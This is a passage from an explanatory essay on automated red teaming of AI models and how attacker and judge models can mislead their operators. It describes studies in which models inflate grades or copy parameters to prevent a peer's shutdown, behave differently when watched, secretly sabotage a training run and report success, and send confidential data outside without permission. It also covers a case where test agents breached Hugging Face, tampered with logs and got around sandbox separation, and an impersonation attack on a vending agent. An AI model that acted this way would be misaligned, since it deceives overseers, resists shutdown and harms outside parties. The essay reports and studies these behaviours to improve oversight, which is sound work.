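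The company also tried GPT-Red on a live product. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents on practical work, runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office through an agent called Vendy, which sets prices and takes orders. GPT-Red received a description of the system and practised on a close simulation of it, then attacked the real agent by posing as a trusted administrator. It achieved all three of its assigned goals, getting Vendy to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. This shows that an attack developed in simulation can work on a real product, although the test involved only one product and an unusually good simulation.

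GPT-Red has had less training on attacks that take several turns of conversation, attacks that use images, and jailbreaks. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* reports that the model is weak at back-and-forth conversation, which human attackers manage easily, and that people still find attacks it misses. When people find a new attack, OpenAI sometimes asks GPT-Red for variations on it.

### Why GPT-5.6 has several failure rates

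OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, a family of three models. It then announced that Sol, the most capable of the three, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. In a direct prompt injection, the user types the attack into the chat to override instructions from the product's developer. MIT Technology Review, citing OpenAI, reported that "fewer than 23%" of some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks worked on GPT-5.6, compared with more than 90% on GPT-5.

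The 0.05% figure and the press figure can both be correct because they are based on different sets of attacks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the 0.05% figure is the number of GPT-Red's successes divided by all its queries to the target, including failed attempts. The press figure covers only attacks chosen for their strength. For example, if 5 of 10,000 queries succeed, the success rate across all queries is 0.05%. If the tester then selects the 20 strongest attacks and 4 of them work, the success rate for that selection is 20%.

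OpenAI has published other failure rates for GPT-5.6 as well:

| Failure rate | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 0.05% | All of GPT-Red's queries in tests of direct prompt injection (Sol) |
| Under 4% | GPT-Red's attempts in the replica of the contest, with attacks hidden in material the target reads |
| Under 23% | Some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks |
| 11% to just under 50% | Groups of attacks, datasets and kinds of task held back from training |

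TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) also highlights the higher success rates of attacks that reach an agent through its tools. OpenAI's figures for the contest replica leave out the safeguards around the model, which would stop some of the attacks in a real product.

A persistent attacker can still succeed when the success rate per attempt is low, as The Decoder notes of the 3.8% rate OpenAI gave for stronger prompt injections. Even at a rate of 0.05%, 1,000 independent attempts would have a 39% chance of at least one success.

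### Training against one tester and facing another

A target that has learned to resist GPT-Red might have learned to resist prompt injection in general, or only the kind that GPT-Red writes. Some of OpenAI's results suggest that the resistance is general. GPT-5.6 resisted all the human-written attacks from the 2025 contest when OpenAI reran them, apart from one that the company attributes to a grading error. It also resisted more than half of the attacks in software tasks, a field that OpenAI had left out of its training on attacks. But people had written the contest attacks against earlier models, and nobody had adapted them to GPT-5.6.

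Yin and colleagues, at Pennsylvania State University and Purdue University, independently tested an attacker that did adapt. Their trained attacker succeeded against Terra, and it also succeeded within ten tries on 93.8% of test cases against Luna, the fastest and cheapest of the GPT-5.6 models. The attacker started as an open-weight model with about four billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. It was trained on one group of software tasks but also worked on shopping and everyday tasks, and on a second benchmark, where it succeeded against Terra in 29.9% of cases within ten tries.

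The same attacker succeeded within ten tries on 47.3% of cases against GPT-6 Luna, a newer OpenAI model that it had not been trained against. Before training, it never succeeded against this model. So resistance to one strong tester did not reliably carry over to another, even a far smaller one.

These rates are not directly comparable with OpenAI's figure of under 4%, because the scenarios differ. Sol may also be harder to break than Terra or Luna, although Terra resisted 94.6% of attacks and Sol 91.0% in OpenAI's own test of known prompt injections in search and software tools.

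The system card has another sign that the gains are specific. In a test of jailbreaks spread over several turns, where GPT-Red had less training, Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5. OpenAI calls those results directional because it is still revising the test. It has since reported that GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than Sol, including over longer exchanges, a finding based partly on newer internal attacker models. Outside testers would need to try other attackers to show how far that improvement extends.

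Even a new attacker model may miss the same weaknesses as the old one if both pursue the same kind of goal. Most prompt injection tests try to make an agent do something unrelated to its task, such as leaking a password. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) instead tests injections that make the agent appear to complete its task while producing a wrong or harmful result. It found that models could resist the usual attacks and still be vulnerable to these.

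### Repetitive attacks

An attacker model may also miss failures because it repeats the same attempt, like the 2022 attacker that built most of its questions around one word. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) looked for the cause of this repetition by changing parts of the training one at a time.

The attacker model's attacks seem to narrow mainly because its reward depends only on success. Attacks that resembled earlier successes worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than attacks that resembled earlier failures, so training kept favouring attacks like those that had already worked. Training the target as well slowed the narrowing but did not prevent it. Halfway through 24 rounds, the attacker's score for retained variety was 0.891 with a learning target and 0.496 with a fixed one. The size of each training update made little difference.

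High success rates can hide how many attacks an attacker model misses. *CoFiBreak* (2026) describes attackers that succeed often but produce near-duplicates for the same harmful request. The paper's own attacker, which was also rewarded for varying its strategies and content, found 1.6 to 2.0 times as many successful strategies as the best rival method, so the rival had evidently missed many workable attacks. The usual measure of variety can also mislead, because it may register two attacks as different only when they concern different harmful requests.

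In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, rewarding the attacker for variety slightly lowered its success rate on the kinds of goal used in training but raised it on new kinds. With some settings, however, the training collapsed and the attacker almost never succeeded.

Repeating what works is sensible when the aim is to break as many scenarios as possible. Kurakin and colleagues let Argon, as the attacker, add each successful approach to a shared record and reuse it in later tasks. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in only 5% of tasks, compared with 35% when the record stayed empty. But a tester who wants to know what else could go wrong needs different attacks. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) points out that a developer who plans to train on the attacks also needs them to be different.

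### Targets that recognise a test

A strong and varied attacker model can still get a misleading result if the target behaves differently when tested. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested *evaluation awareness*. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that a model may behave well because it detects a test, or behave badly because it has worked out that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

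There is good evidence that models can, to some extent, tell tests from real use. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites a study by Needham and colleagues in which leading models distinguished records of tests from records of real use better than chance, but worse than a simple human baseline. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models and found that a simple classifier could use their internal activity to separate test prompts from real ones, with a score above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This shows that the models contain the information, but not that they use it to decide how to act.

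Other experiments suggest that a model's reasoning about being tested sometimes changes its behavior. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes work in which a model took covert actions at a different rate when researchers added or removed this reasoning. It also cites work in which the effect varied in size and direction between models, so a tester cannot correct every result by the same amount.

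*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) tested several models in simulated environments after a security incident at the UK's AI Security Institute. Most of the models considered, in a majority of runs, whether the internet services they reached were simulated. They often concluded in the same run both that the services were real and that they were simulated. Every model except GPT-6 Astra said the services were real more often than it said they were simulated.

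Such counts rely on what a model writes down. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the Beam model mentioned being tested during safety tests and during ordinary use. The rates were similar except in the jailbreak test, the most relevant test here. The report also cautions that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it.

The jailbreak result is hard to interpret because real jailbreaks are strange too, and a model might mistake them for tests just as often. If so, its behaviour under test would be a fair guide to its behaviour under real attack. To find out, a developer would have to compare the test with real attacks rather than with ordinary conversations, which contain few attacks.

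More realistic tests reduce the problem. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 in simulated deployment, and three measures of evaluation awareness all came within 2.6 times their level in real use, much closer than in traditional safety tests. OpenAI's system card describes how the company uses this method, in which the new model writes a new final reply to past conversations with an earlier model. This works well for estimating how often ordinary use goes wrong, but a newly invented attack has no past conversation to reuse, so the tester has to build a realistic setting around it.

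## Whether an attacker model does what it was asked to do

An attacker model that can find a flaw may still give its operator a false picture of the target. It may refuse part of the job, misreport what happened, or go beyond its authorised scope, meaning the systems and actions that the person in charge of the test has permitted. The final report may read the same in all these cases as it would if the model had been unable to find the flaw. To tell the cases apart, the operator needs the log, which records each message the model sent and each command it ran.

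| What went wrong | In the log | In the final report |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | Genuine attempts, all unsuccessful | No flaw |
| Refusal | Few or no attempts at some goals | Often no flaw |
| Misreporting | A result that differs from the report | A missing or invented flaw |
| Exceeding the scope | Actions that nobody permitted | Possibly no mention of them |

### Refusal

Safety training teaches a model to refuse requests based largely on what they ask for. A tester checking whether a chatbot will give instructions for self-harm needs the same kind of prompt as someone who wants to use those instructions, and the attacker model usually can't check which of them is asking. If it accepted anyone's claim to be a tester, people could use that claim as a jailbreak. Effective safety training therefore also leads the model to refuse some legitimate work.

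Help Net Security reports that leading models with strong safety training decline to build attacks in sensitive categories, such as self-harm and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Dreadnode told the outlet that its full evaluations in the weapons and child safety categories were still in progress.

The gaps in coverage thus tend to fall on the most dangerous subjects. Suppose an operator sets 100 goals, 20 of them about weapons, and the attacker model declines all 20. The target gives way on 40 of the other 80. Software that counts a refusal as a failed attack will report a success rate of 40%, and software that leaves refusals out will report 50%. If the attacker had tried every goal, the rate could have been anything from 40% to 60%. More generally, if the attacker declines a share d of the goals and succeeds on a share s of the rest, the rate lies between

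(1 − d) × s and (1 − d) × s + d

Neither reported figure contains any evidence about weapons, so the operator should list the refused goals separately.

Open refusals are easy to count, but an attacker model may also write a weakened version of the attack or stop early, and some have stopped once the target complied. Because the log still shows attempts, the result looks like inability. One way to check for this is to repeat the test with a helpful-only model, a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. If this version succeeds where the ordinary one failed, refusal is the likely explanation.

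Few testers outside the developers have access to helpful-only versions of the leading models. The rest can choose a less restrictive model, as Dreadnode did, or retrain an open-weight one. But the substitute may be weaker than the model that refused, and a weak attacker usually fails against a strong target. A model that no longer refuses may also still report its results inaccurately or act outside the scope it was given.

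### A model that grades another model

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), by Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues at two University of California campuses, gives striking evidence of misreporting. The team tested eight models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and three open-weight models from Chinese companies (GLM 4.7, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.1). Each worked as an agent at a fictional company, where it either assessed another model, its "peer", or managed the files that held the peer's parameters. If the agent did its job faithfully, the company would shut the peer down, and nobody told the agent to prevent the shutdown.

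The agent learned of its history with the peer from a company file or a memory summary, which included a trust score. According to *Peer preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication, the score was 9.5 out of 10 for a cooperative peer, 5.2 for a neutral one and 2.1 for an uncooperative one. The replication also describes the grading tasks:

- The agent scored 20 of the peer's answers against a benchmark. The answers were bad enough to fail, and a failing score would retire the peer.
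- The agent summarised a year of financial losses and gave a grade from A to C. Company rules required a C, which would trigger the shutdown.
- The agent scored the peer's answers once after a warning that the company was monitoring it and once without monitoring.

All eight models in the study showed some peer-preservation, meaning they acted to protect another model. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that some raised a peer's score above the shutdown threshold. Gemini 3 Pro gave elaborate technical reasons for marking wrong answers as correct, and noted in its written reasoning that this would lift the peer over the threshold. Some models graded accurately when they believed they were being observed and inflated the scores otherwise. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse openly, calling the shutdown unethical.

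The highest rates in Kahn's study are 99.7% for Gemini 3 Flash disabling a cooperative peer's shutdown mechanism and up to 97% for Gemini 3 Pro copying a peer's parameters to another server. These rates do not cover inflated grading, which is harder to measure because an honest judge also makes mistakes. The researchers therefore compared the grades with a baseline and reported the difference, so that a high grade counts against a model only to the extent that it exceeds ordinary error.

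The replication covered five of the models, with 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and type of peer. It confirmed the direction of the effect in most scenarios but not its size. Results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within ten percentage points of the original, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 points.

It also replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. The four models in this test misgraded people and AI systems at similar rates, so loyalty among AI systems looks doubtful as an explanation. A general reluctance to harm whoever receives the grade fits the results better. That would still be a problem for testers, who need accurate grades.

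Ordinary incompetence does not explain the results well either. A classifier found that in 99% of misconduct cases, Kimi K2.5's written reasoning noted a conflict with the instructions and gave a reason for going ahead. This analysis seems to cover the file-copying tasks but not the grading, and the classifier was a small language model.

Information about a peer can also make a model more likely to preserve itself. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang asked four models to make shutdown decisions. Mentioning a peer raised GPT-4o's rate of self-preservation from 1% to 43% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 2% to 83%.

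### What the invented company can and cannot show

Some critics argued that the results reflect the structure of the experiment and that the models may have recognised that they were in a simulation, according to Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026). Peter Wallich of the Constellation Institute objected to describing the models in human terms and preferred to say that "models are just doing weird things". John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai was not surprised by the results, because models learn from human writing and people tend to protect one another. Potter replied that "peer-preservation" describes an outcome and that the team had never claimed the models had a motive to protect one another.

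Potter's reply is adequate for a single test result, since an inflated grade misleads the operator whatever its cause. But an operator who wants to know how often this happens in ordinary testing needs some idea of the cause. A typical judge model in red teaming receives a goal and an answer. It has no record of past cooperation with the target and isn't told that a bad score will end the target's existence. If those details cause the misgrading, it should be much less common in ordinary tests.

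Kahn describes Google DeepMind research in which models almost stopped scheming to preserve themselves once the prompts no longer stressed the importance of the goal. Song told him that her team's prompts contained no such language, but they did contain a trust score and a shutdown rule, which could have suggested the behaviour without asking for it. Song's team also ran the file tasks in software that companies use to build agents, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still frequently copied the parameters. The company and its files were still invented.

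The experiments show that a capable model can knowingly misgrade another model without being told to, but they give no usable estimate of how often a judge does this in a normal red-teaming run.

### When a judge knows how its label will be used

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, came closer to normal testing. They used 18 transcripts of simulated audits in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused, on ethical grounds, to help an operator with either political surveillance or experiments meant to distress AI systems. They asked a judge model to label whether Sonnet 4.6 had followed the operator's instructions. The correct label was "non-compliant" every time.

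In the main condition, the judge's prompt stated that developers would use "non-compliant" transcripts as negative examples to train future models out of such refusals. A second version stated that a "compliant" label would discourage obedience instead. The table shows how often two of the judges gave the wrong label, with 90 calls per figure.

| Condition | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 |
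|---|---|---|
| Correct label would discourage refusals | 86% | 74% |
| Consequence reversed | 17% | 3% |
| Correct label would discourage refusals, stricter definition of compliance | 7% | 7% |
| Correct label would discourage refusals, option to decline | 4% | 17% |

The transcripts and their correct labels stayed the same throughout, so the drop when the consequence was reversed must come from the stated use of the label, not from difficulty reading the transcripts.

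Some of the errors came from the looser definition rather than from deliberate mislabeling. When the prompt mentioned no consequence, Mythos Preview still gave the wrong label in 28% of calls, and the judges' reasoning in such cases usually treated an ethical refusal as obedience to some higher rule. The stricter definition ruled out this reading. But Mythos Preview then returned no usable label in 76% of calls, and most such responses from the Claude judges were deliberate refusals. This is an improvement for a tester, who can see that a label is missing but not that it is wrong. Even with a formal option to decline, the Claude judges gave the wrong label in 4% to 27% of calls and never gave the correct one under the looser definition.

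Judges from other companies made far fewer errors. In the main condition, the error rate was 11% for GPT-5.5 and 1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Lynch and colleagues warn against reading this as a ranking, because they chose refusals of a kind that Claude models tend to defend and did not search equally hard for subjects that might sway the other models.

Another test used an auditor, an agent that ran a whole simulated audit before labelling the target. In the main condition, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the wrong label in all ten of its runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in seven of ten and GPT-5.4 in none of ten. With the consequence reversed, there were no wrong labels in 30 runs. In one run, Opus 4.6 accurately described the target's refusal in its written report but then labelled the target compliant, so software that collected only the labels would have discarded the correct account.

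In red teaming, unlike in this experiment, the developer usually trains the target to refuse more when a judge counts a jailbreak as successful. The Claude judges in the study seemed to favour refusals, so a similar judge might be less likely to hide a successful jailbreak and more likely to report one that did not happen. In either case, an operator can reduce the pressure on the judge by leaving the consequences of its verdict out of the prompt, though the judge may still guess them from its role or from file names.

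An agent that does the work as well as describing it can mislead in more ways. In another of Lynch and colleagues' scenarios, Gemini 3.1 Pro managed a training run that it had objected to, secretly made the run ineffective and reported a routine success. It admitted the change only after the project leader asked whether the summary had left anything out. Gemini covertly did something similar in 11 of 20 runs, compared with 1 of 220 runs across the eleven other models. However, it wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that the situation might be a test, and the researchers had developed the scenario partly by trying it on Gemini, so the rate is weak evidence of how often this would happen in real use.

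### Judges that favour their own answers

A judge may also be biased even when no consequences are stated. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) defines self-preference bias as the tendency of language models to favour their own responses when they act as judges. If a target model serves as its own judge, as in one version of the general-purpose attacker experiment from 2026, this bias could make it too lenient about its own failures.

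A model may prefer its own answer because that answer is better. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) therefore separated justified from unjustified self-preference. Adjusting the model's internal activity reduced unjustified self-preference by up to 97%, but the method was unstable where the preference was justified.

Even a preference for an inferior answer may be honest confusion. A judge that could not solve a problem may be unable to recognise the right solution and simply guess. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's own inferior answer with an equally unsuccessful one from another model. They then calculated

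excess self-preference = P(judge picks its own inferior answer) − P(judge picks the other model's inferior answer)

with the same better answer as the alternative in both cases. On a reading-comprehension test, Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 35.3%. The excess was only 6.5 percentage points, though still statistically significant. For a Qwen model on the same test, an apparent bias of 30.0% became an excess of −6.5 points, so it slightly preferred other models' wrong answers to its own.

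The team reproduced four earlier studies, and only about half of the findings stayed significant. The paper's introduction attributes an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference to the judge's uncertainty, though the abstract states this less clearly. Self-preference seems to be real for some models but much smaller than the earlier studies suggested.

A judge's bias toward its own writing may matter even less in red teaming. The experiments had judges choose between two answers, while a red-team judge usually scores one. When the same model is both attacker and judge, as in Dreadnode's test, it scores the target's answer, not its own writing. The bias is most likely to matter when the judge and target are the same model or closely related, which a tester can generally avoid.

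### Checking the tester

An operator can check for refusal and misreporting by giving the tester a target with a planted weakness, or by mixing transcripts of confirmed successes into the judge's queue. If the planted weakness is missing from the report, the log helps to show why. A log with no attempt suggests refusal, one with only failed attempts suggests inability, and one with a successful attack suggests a judge error or misreporting.

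If the tester reports all m planted flaws, and the chance of reporting each is independent, the operator can be 95% confident that its reporting rate is at least

0.05^(1/m)

For 20 planted flaws, this is 86%. The figure applies only to flaws like the planted ones, so a check using 20 jailbreaks about insults would not show whether the tester fails to report jailbreaks about weapons. An operator worried about motivated errors could also repeat the check with different stated consequences, as Lynch and colleagues did.

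The tester must not be able to recognise planted flaws as planted, which is hard to ensure. In *CrossAudit*, Dong and Chen (2026) describe a system in which a model from one company audits scientific work by a model from another. They planted 43 defects in 30 pieces of work and ran each configuration once. A later audit of their own files voided the trial's blinding, the precautions meant to keep the auditors from knowing the answers. The corrected results show that models from two companies interpreted the same rulebook differently, but not that either was better.

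Using testers from different developers can expose misreporting that would go unnoticed with a single tester. In Lynch and colleagues' audits, the conflict between Opus 4.6's labels and GPT-5.4's would have prompted a human check. Agreement between testers is weaker evidence, because models from different companies often make the same errors. Dong and Chen accept this and add checks by ordinary scripts that no model can overrule. A script could check a report's arithmetic, though not whether an answer is harmful. Dreadnode's test, for example, reported 573 findings and 253 refusals from a total of 674 attacks. These cannot all be separate attacks, and a script would have flagged the overlap.

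People should also read a random sample of the logs, including those for goals the tester seems to have skipped. If the tester has falsified 7% of its logs, a sample of 42 has about a 95% chance of including at least one false log. The reader can recognise it as false only by comparing it with a record that the tester could not alter. Similarly, in CrossAudit, neither the model that does the work nor the one that audits it can change the other's records.

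Finally, the tester itself should stay the same between runs. After publishing their peer-preservation study, Potter and colleagues reran Gemini 3 Flash with an unchanged set-up and got different results. The replication suggests that Google's service may have changed, but outsiders can't verify this for a model they reach only over the internet. If the tester changes between runs, a developer who retests a product can't tell whether the product improved or the tester got worse. Using a stored copy of an open-weight model, or a dated version that the provider promises not to alter, avoids this problem. When a stronger tester becomes available, the developer can run both for a while and compare them.

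### Security tests that reached real systems

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining what had happened (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

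The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill scored by software. In his summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) says that within four hours they had found a way to cheat that worked throughout the test. They then spent days trying to make the scorer accept the cheating, and some tried to tamper with logs. About 1,200 agents were supposed to be working in separate sandboxes (closed-off computing environments), but they communicated through an unauthorised message board.

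noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* gives further figures from the report. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to learn how the scorer worked. The investigators also found that 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed, which is why a log under the tester's control makes poor evidence. At least one agent declined to take part, having concluded that the activity was malicious, but the attack went ahead without it.

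OpenAI's technical report, published in August, indicates that outsiders noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably carried it out.

The investigation is valuable because it did not rely only on OpenAI's account, but OpenAI controlled the terms of access and redacted parts of the report. The investigators say that, except where they note otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. A commenter on the investigation's LessWrong page criticised OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent inquiry, and called for the kind of access that official accident investigators have.

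The Hugging Face breach was one of several cases. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 test runs, though a single run may have included several.

The operators of these agents gave them tasks that called for breaking into systems, to measure how well they could hack. The agents were not testing other language models, so the incidents are not evidence of how often an attacker model exceeds its scope during red teaming.

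### What carries over to attacker models

An attacker model that can only send text to a target and read the replies has no direct route to anyone else's systems. Neither does a scanner with a fixed library, provided its operator has given it the right address. The incidents offer few lessons for either setup.

The comparison is much closer for an agent that writes and runs its own code, as Dreadnode's does, if it also has access to a live network and pursues a score. In the Hugging Face case, the agents seem to have attacked an outside company to get information about how to score well. A red-teaming agent also works towards a judge's verdict. If it could reach the judge's files or instructions, it might raise its score by deceiving the judge, which would be easier than breaking a strong target. The operator would then see a high attack success rate and might wrongly attribute it to weaknesses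 in the target.

Jailbreak tests carry less of this risk than hacking tests, because they need only conversation, while a hacking test encourages the very behaviour that went wrong. The risk is harder to dismiss for prompt injection tests, where testers attack agents that use email, websites and company software. Some of these tests take place on live products, as OpenAI's vending-machine trial did, and an attacking agent that needs network access to reach the product could use it to reach other things.

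Another objection is that a misconfigured test is the operator's mistake, not the agent's. If nobody told an agent that a system was real or forbidden, it has not disobeyed anyone. Whose mistake it was affects what to fix, because better instructions would help only an agent that lacked them, though it makes little difference to the organisation whose systems the agent enters. The Hugging Face case is also hard to explain by missing instructions alone, because the agents got around a separation OpenAI had put between sandboxes.

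An agent still needs a written scope that names the systems and accounts it may touch, the actions it may take there, what it may do with any data it finds, and when it must stop. Network rules, credentials with limited access and spending caps can stop an agent that goes outside this scope, as long as the agent can't change them. The operator should test these barriers before the run and monitor the network from outside the sandbox. The leak between OpenAI's sandboxes involved many agents, so checking one agent at a time may miss such a problem.

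The scope should also cover what an agent does with its findings. Lynch and colleagues placed 13 models in a fictional AI company whose managers were publishing a misleading safety result. In nine of 260 runs, models tried to send confidential information outside the company without permission, including three of the 20 runs with Claude Opus 4.7. An attacker model could be in a similar position if it finds a serious flaw and its operator ignores it. Its concern might be justified, but publishing the flaw could expose users before the developer has fixed it.

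A tester can also cause harm while staying within its own permissions. For example, it may edit only a test document, but plant a prompt injection there that leads the target to email a real customer. The operator therefore also has to limit what the target can do during the test, for instance by replacing real inboxes and payment systems with copies.

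## Human testers, standards of harm, and responsibility

An operator checking an attacker model's logs may read threats, slurs, descriptions of sexual abuse and encouragement of suicide. In manual red teaming, people write the requests for this material and read the replies, often for hours at a time. The main moral argument for automation is that it spares them this work. The strength of that argument depends on how much harm the work does and whether automation removes the harmful part.

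### What the work does to people

Zhang, Amores and colleagues surveyed 67 people and interviewed 22 between June and August 2023 for *AURA* (2024). All of them worked with harmful content as moderators, data labellers or red teamers. Only nine of the people surveyed and seven of those interviewed did any red teaming, and most of these also did other content work.

Some participants described moral injury, which is lasting distress from doing or witnessing something that violates one's moral beliefs. One interviewee had to read white supremacist blogs, learn how the bloggers used language and share this with the team. Zhang and colleagues found that the better people were at red teaming a model, the worse they could feel about having made it produce harmful output. Participants also reported guilt and intrusive thoughts outside working hours.

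On average, though, participants rated their sleep at 3.46 out of 5, between fair and good, and nightmares or intrusive thoughts were rare. Sleep was worse among people with more weekly hours of exposure (a correlation of 0.36) and among those who worked longer without a break (0.43). Squaring these correlations shows that each measure is associated with only about 13% and 18% of the variation in sleep, respectively, so other factors must matter a good deal too. A survey taken at one time also can't show that exposure caused the poor sleep.

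These figures cover all 67 people, and red teamers may differ from the rest. Red teamers' median exposure was 15 hours a week, while 61% of the whole group spent 30 to 40 hours. But red teamers also help to create the material. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) argues that this makes the work harmful in a way that moderation is not, because the tester has to play an abuser or extremist.

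Pendse and colleagues argue mostly by analogy. Veterans who killed in war have more symptoms of post-traumatic stress than other veterans, even after researchers adjust for exposure to violence. Some actors have nightmares about their characters' traumas. In a virtual-reality experiment, people who gave electric shocks to a simulated learner showed physical signs of stress even though they knew she wasn't real. The stress was weaker when she appeared only as text, the condition most like testing a chatbot. Killing a person is very different from typing to a language model, and Pendse and colleagues acknowledge that red teamers in an Anthropic study felt positive about their tasks. There is good reason to think red teaming hurts some people, but these studies give no reliable estimate of how many.

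Pendse and colleagues suggest protections borrowed from other professions, such as debriefing sessions like those actors use, separate accounts for playing malicious users, and a varied mix of assignments. Offering therapy may not be enough. Everyone in the AURA survey had access to professional support, but only five of the nine red teamers had used it. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, point out that organisers who call an event safe because nobody used the on-call therapists may be overlooking people who needed help. Stigma, job insecurity and demanding performance targets can all deter people from seeking it.

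### What automation removes

Inventing and writing attacks seems to be a large part of what causes moral injury in human testers, and an attacker model spares them that work. Even a prepared list of prompts can help. One red teamer told Zhang and colleagues that using a list was reassuring because they could think, "okay, I didn't come up with this".

The case is weaker for reading, because a judge model can discard most of the harmless answers but somebody still has to check the ones it is unsure about, and a much larger share of those is harmful. In the comparison of eight evaluators described earlier, about one answer in 22 was harmful overall, compared with more than one in three of those on which the evaluators disagreed. Someone who read only the disputed answers would still see most of the harmful ones, with much less harmless text in between. If the company uses the time saved to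 run ten times as many tests, the same person could read far more harmful material than before.

Gillespie and colleagues also warn that automation may make the remaining human work less visible and draw money away from the support those workers need. They make this argument in an essay, not an empirical study, but the risk is plausible because a company that describes its testing as automated has less reason to budget for the people who check it.

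### Local and lived knowledge

People also bring knowledge that the operator of an attacker model may lack. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside the Seoul area. Koreans have a derogatory word for these universities, *jibangdae*, and their graduates face prejudice in hiring, dating and marriage. In sessions of two hours or more, the participants tried to get language models to express this prejudice, using strategies based on their own experiences of discrimination.

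Kim and colleagues chose the stereotype that favours graduates of famous universities partly because it passes for meritocracy. A tester from elsewhere could easily miss it, since the preference may look like a fair judgement of ability. They also cite a study in which members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversations as more harmful than outsiders did. If outsiders write the judge model's instructions, the model may give consistent verdicts but fail to flag harm that the group would recognise.

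The work caused participants stress and negative thoughts about their own group, though protecting others also gave them a sense of agency. The study probably understates the risk to vulnerable people, because the researchers excluded seven applicants who showed signs of trauma. It was also small, and each person took part in only one session. Still, it complicates the moral case for automation, because the people the work may hurt most are sometimes the best able to do it, and some find it worthwhile.

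Employing human testers does not guarantee this kind of knowledge. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with those who did. Their average age was 26, and only two were women. Ren and colleagues found that organisations sidelined vulnerable testers and that subtle risks to vulnerable users went unnoticed until after release. A developer that replaced such a team with an attacker model might lose little local knowledge, because the team may never have had much influence.

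Automation also threatens paid work. Gillespie and colleagues describe companies shifting red teaming to outside vendors, often overseas, where workers have fewer protections and little chance of a career. Many of these jobs are poor, but losing one still harms someone who depends on the income. Developers also have a reason to keep some of these workers, because checking an attacker model requires people who can recognise a successful attack and plant realistic flaws, and people probably need practice to learn these skills.

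### One request in two countries

Suppose a user asks a chatbot where gay men meet in their city. This is an ordinary question about nightlife in a country where same-sex relationships are legal, but where they are a crime, the answer could help the police or a violent gang find victims.

An automated test could miss the problem at several points. The attacker model will probably never generate the question unless somebody has listed it as a goal, because it doesn't look like an attack. If it does, a judge model instructed to flag help with violence may treat the answer as an ordinary list of bars. Even if the judge flags the answer, the overall attack success rate may barely change. If 2% of the test conversations are set in the dangerous country and the chatbot gives the list in every one, the rate rises by only two percentage points.

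Making the chatbot refuse everywhere would deny harmless information to people in the first country. A better test would state the user's country in both the goal and the judge's instructions. Language models contain a good deal of information about different countries' laws, so this test would probably catch the example. It would work less well for recent slang, coded insults or prejudices that few people have written about.

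Knowing the local law doesn't settle what counts as harm. A judge model told to flag anything that helps people break local law would flag the list of bars, but it might also flag advice to gay men on avoiding arrest. That advice protects the people the list endangers. Someone has to decide whether the test should protect them or uphold the law that threatens them, and making the judge model more accurate won't settle that. Local testers may disagree about it too.

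Gillespie and colleagues see a precedent in social media, where platforms that relied on their own employees to decide what was harmful often underestimated harms to women and to ethnic and sexual minorities. The same can happen in red teaming. Automation may make it worse, because a judge model that follows a single set of instructions repeats their author's omissions in every answer it grades, whereas a varied group of human testers will have different blind spots.

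This suggests that local people are most needed to choose the goals and write the criteria. Once they have identified a dangerous question, an attacker model can rephrase it thousands of times in many languages. The developer should record who wrote each criterion and whom it is meant to protect, so that others can challenge it.

### Who does what in an audit

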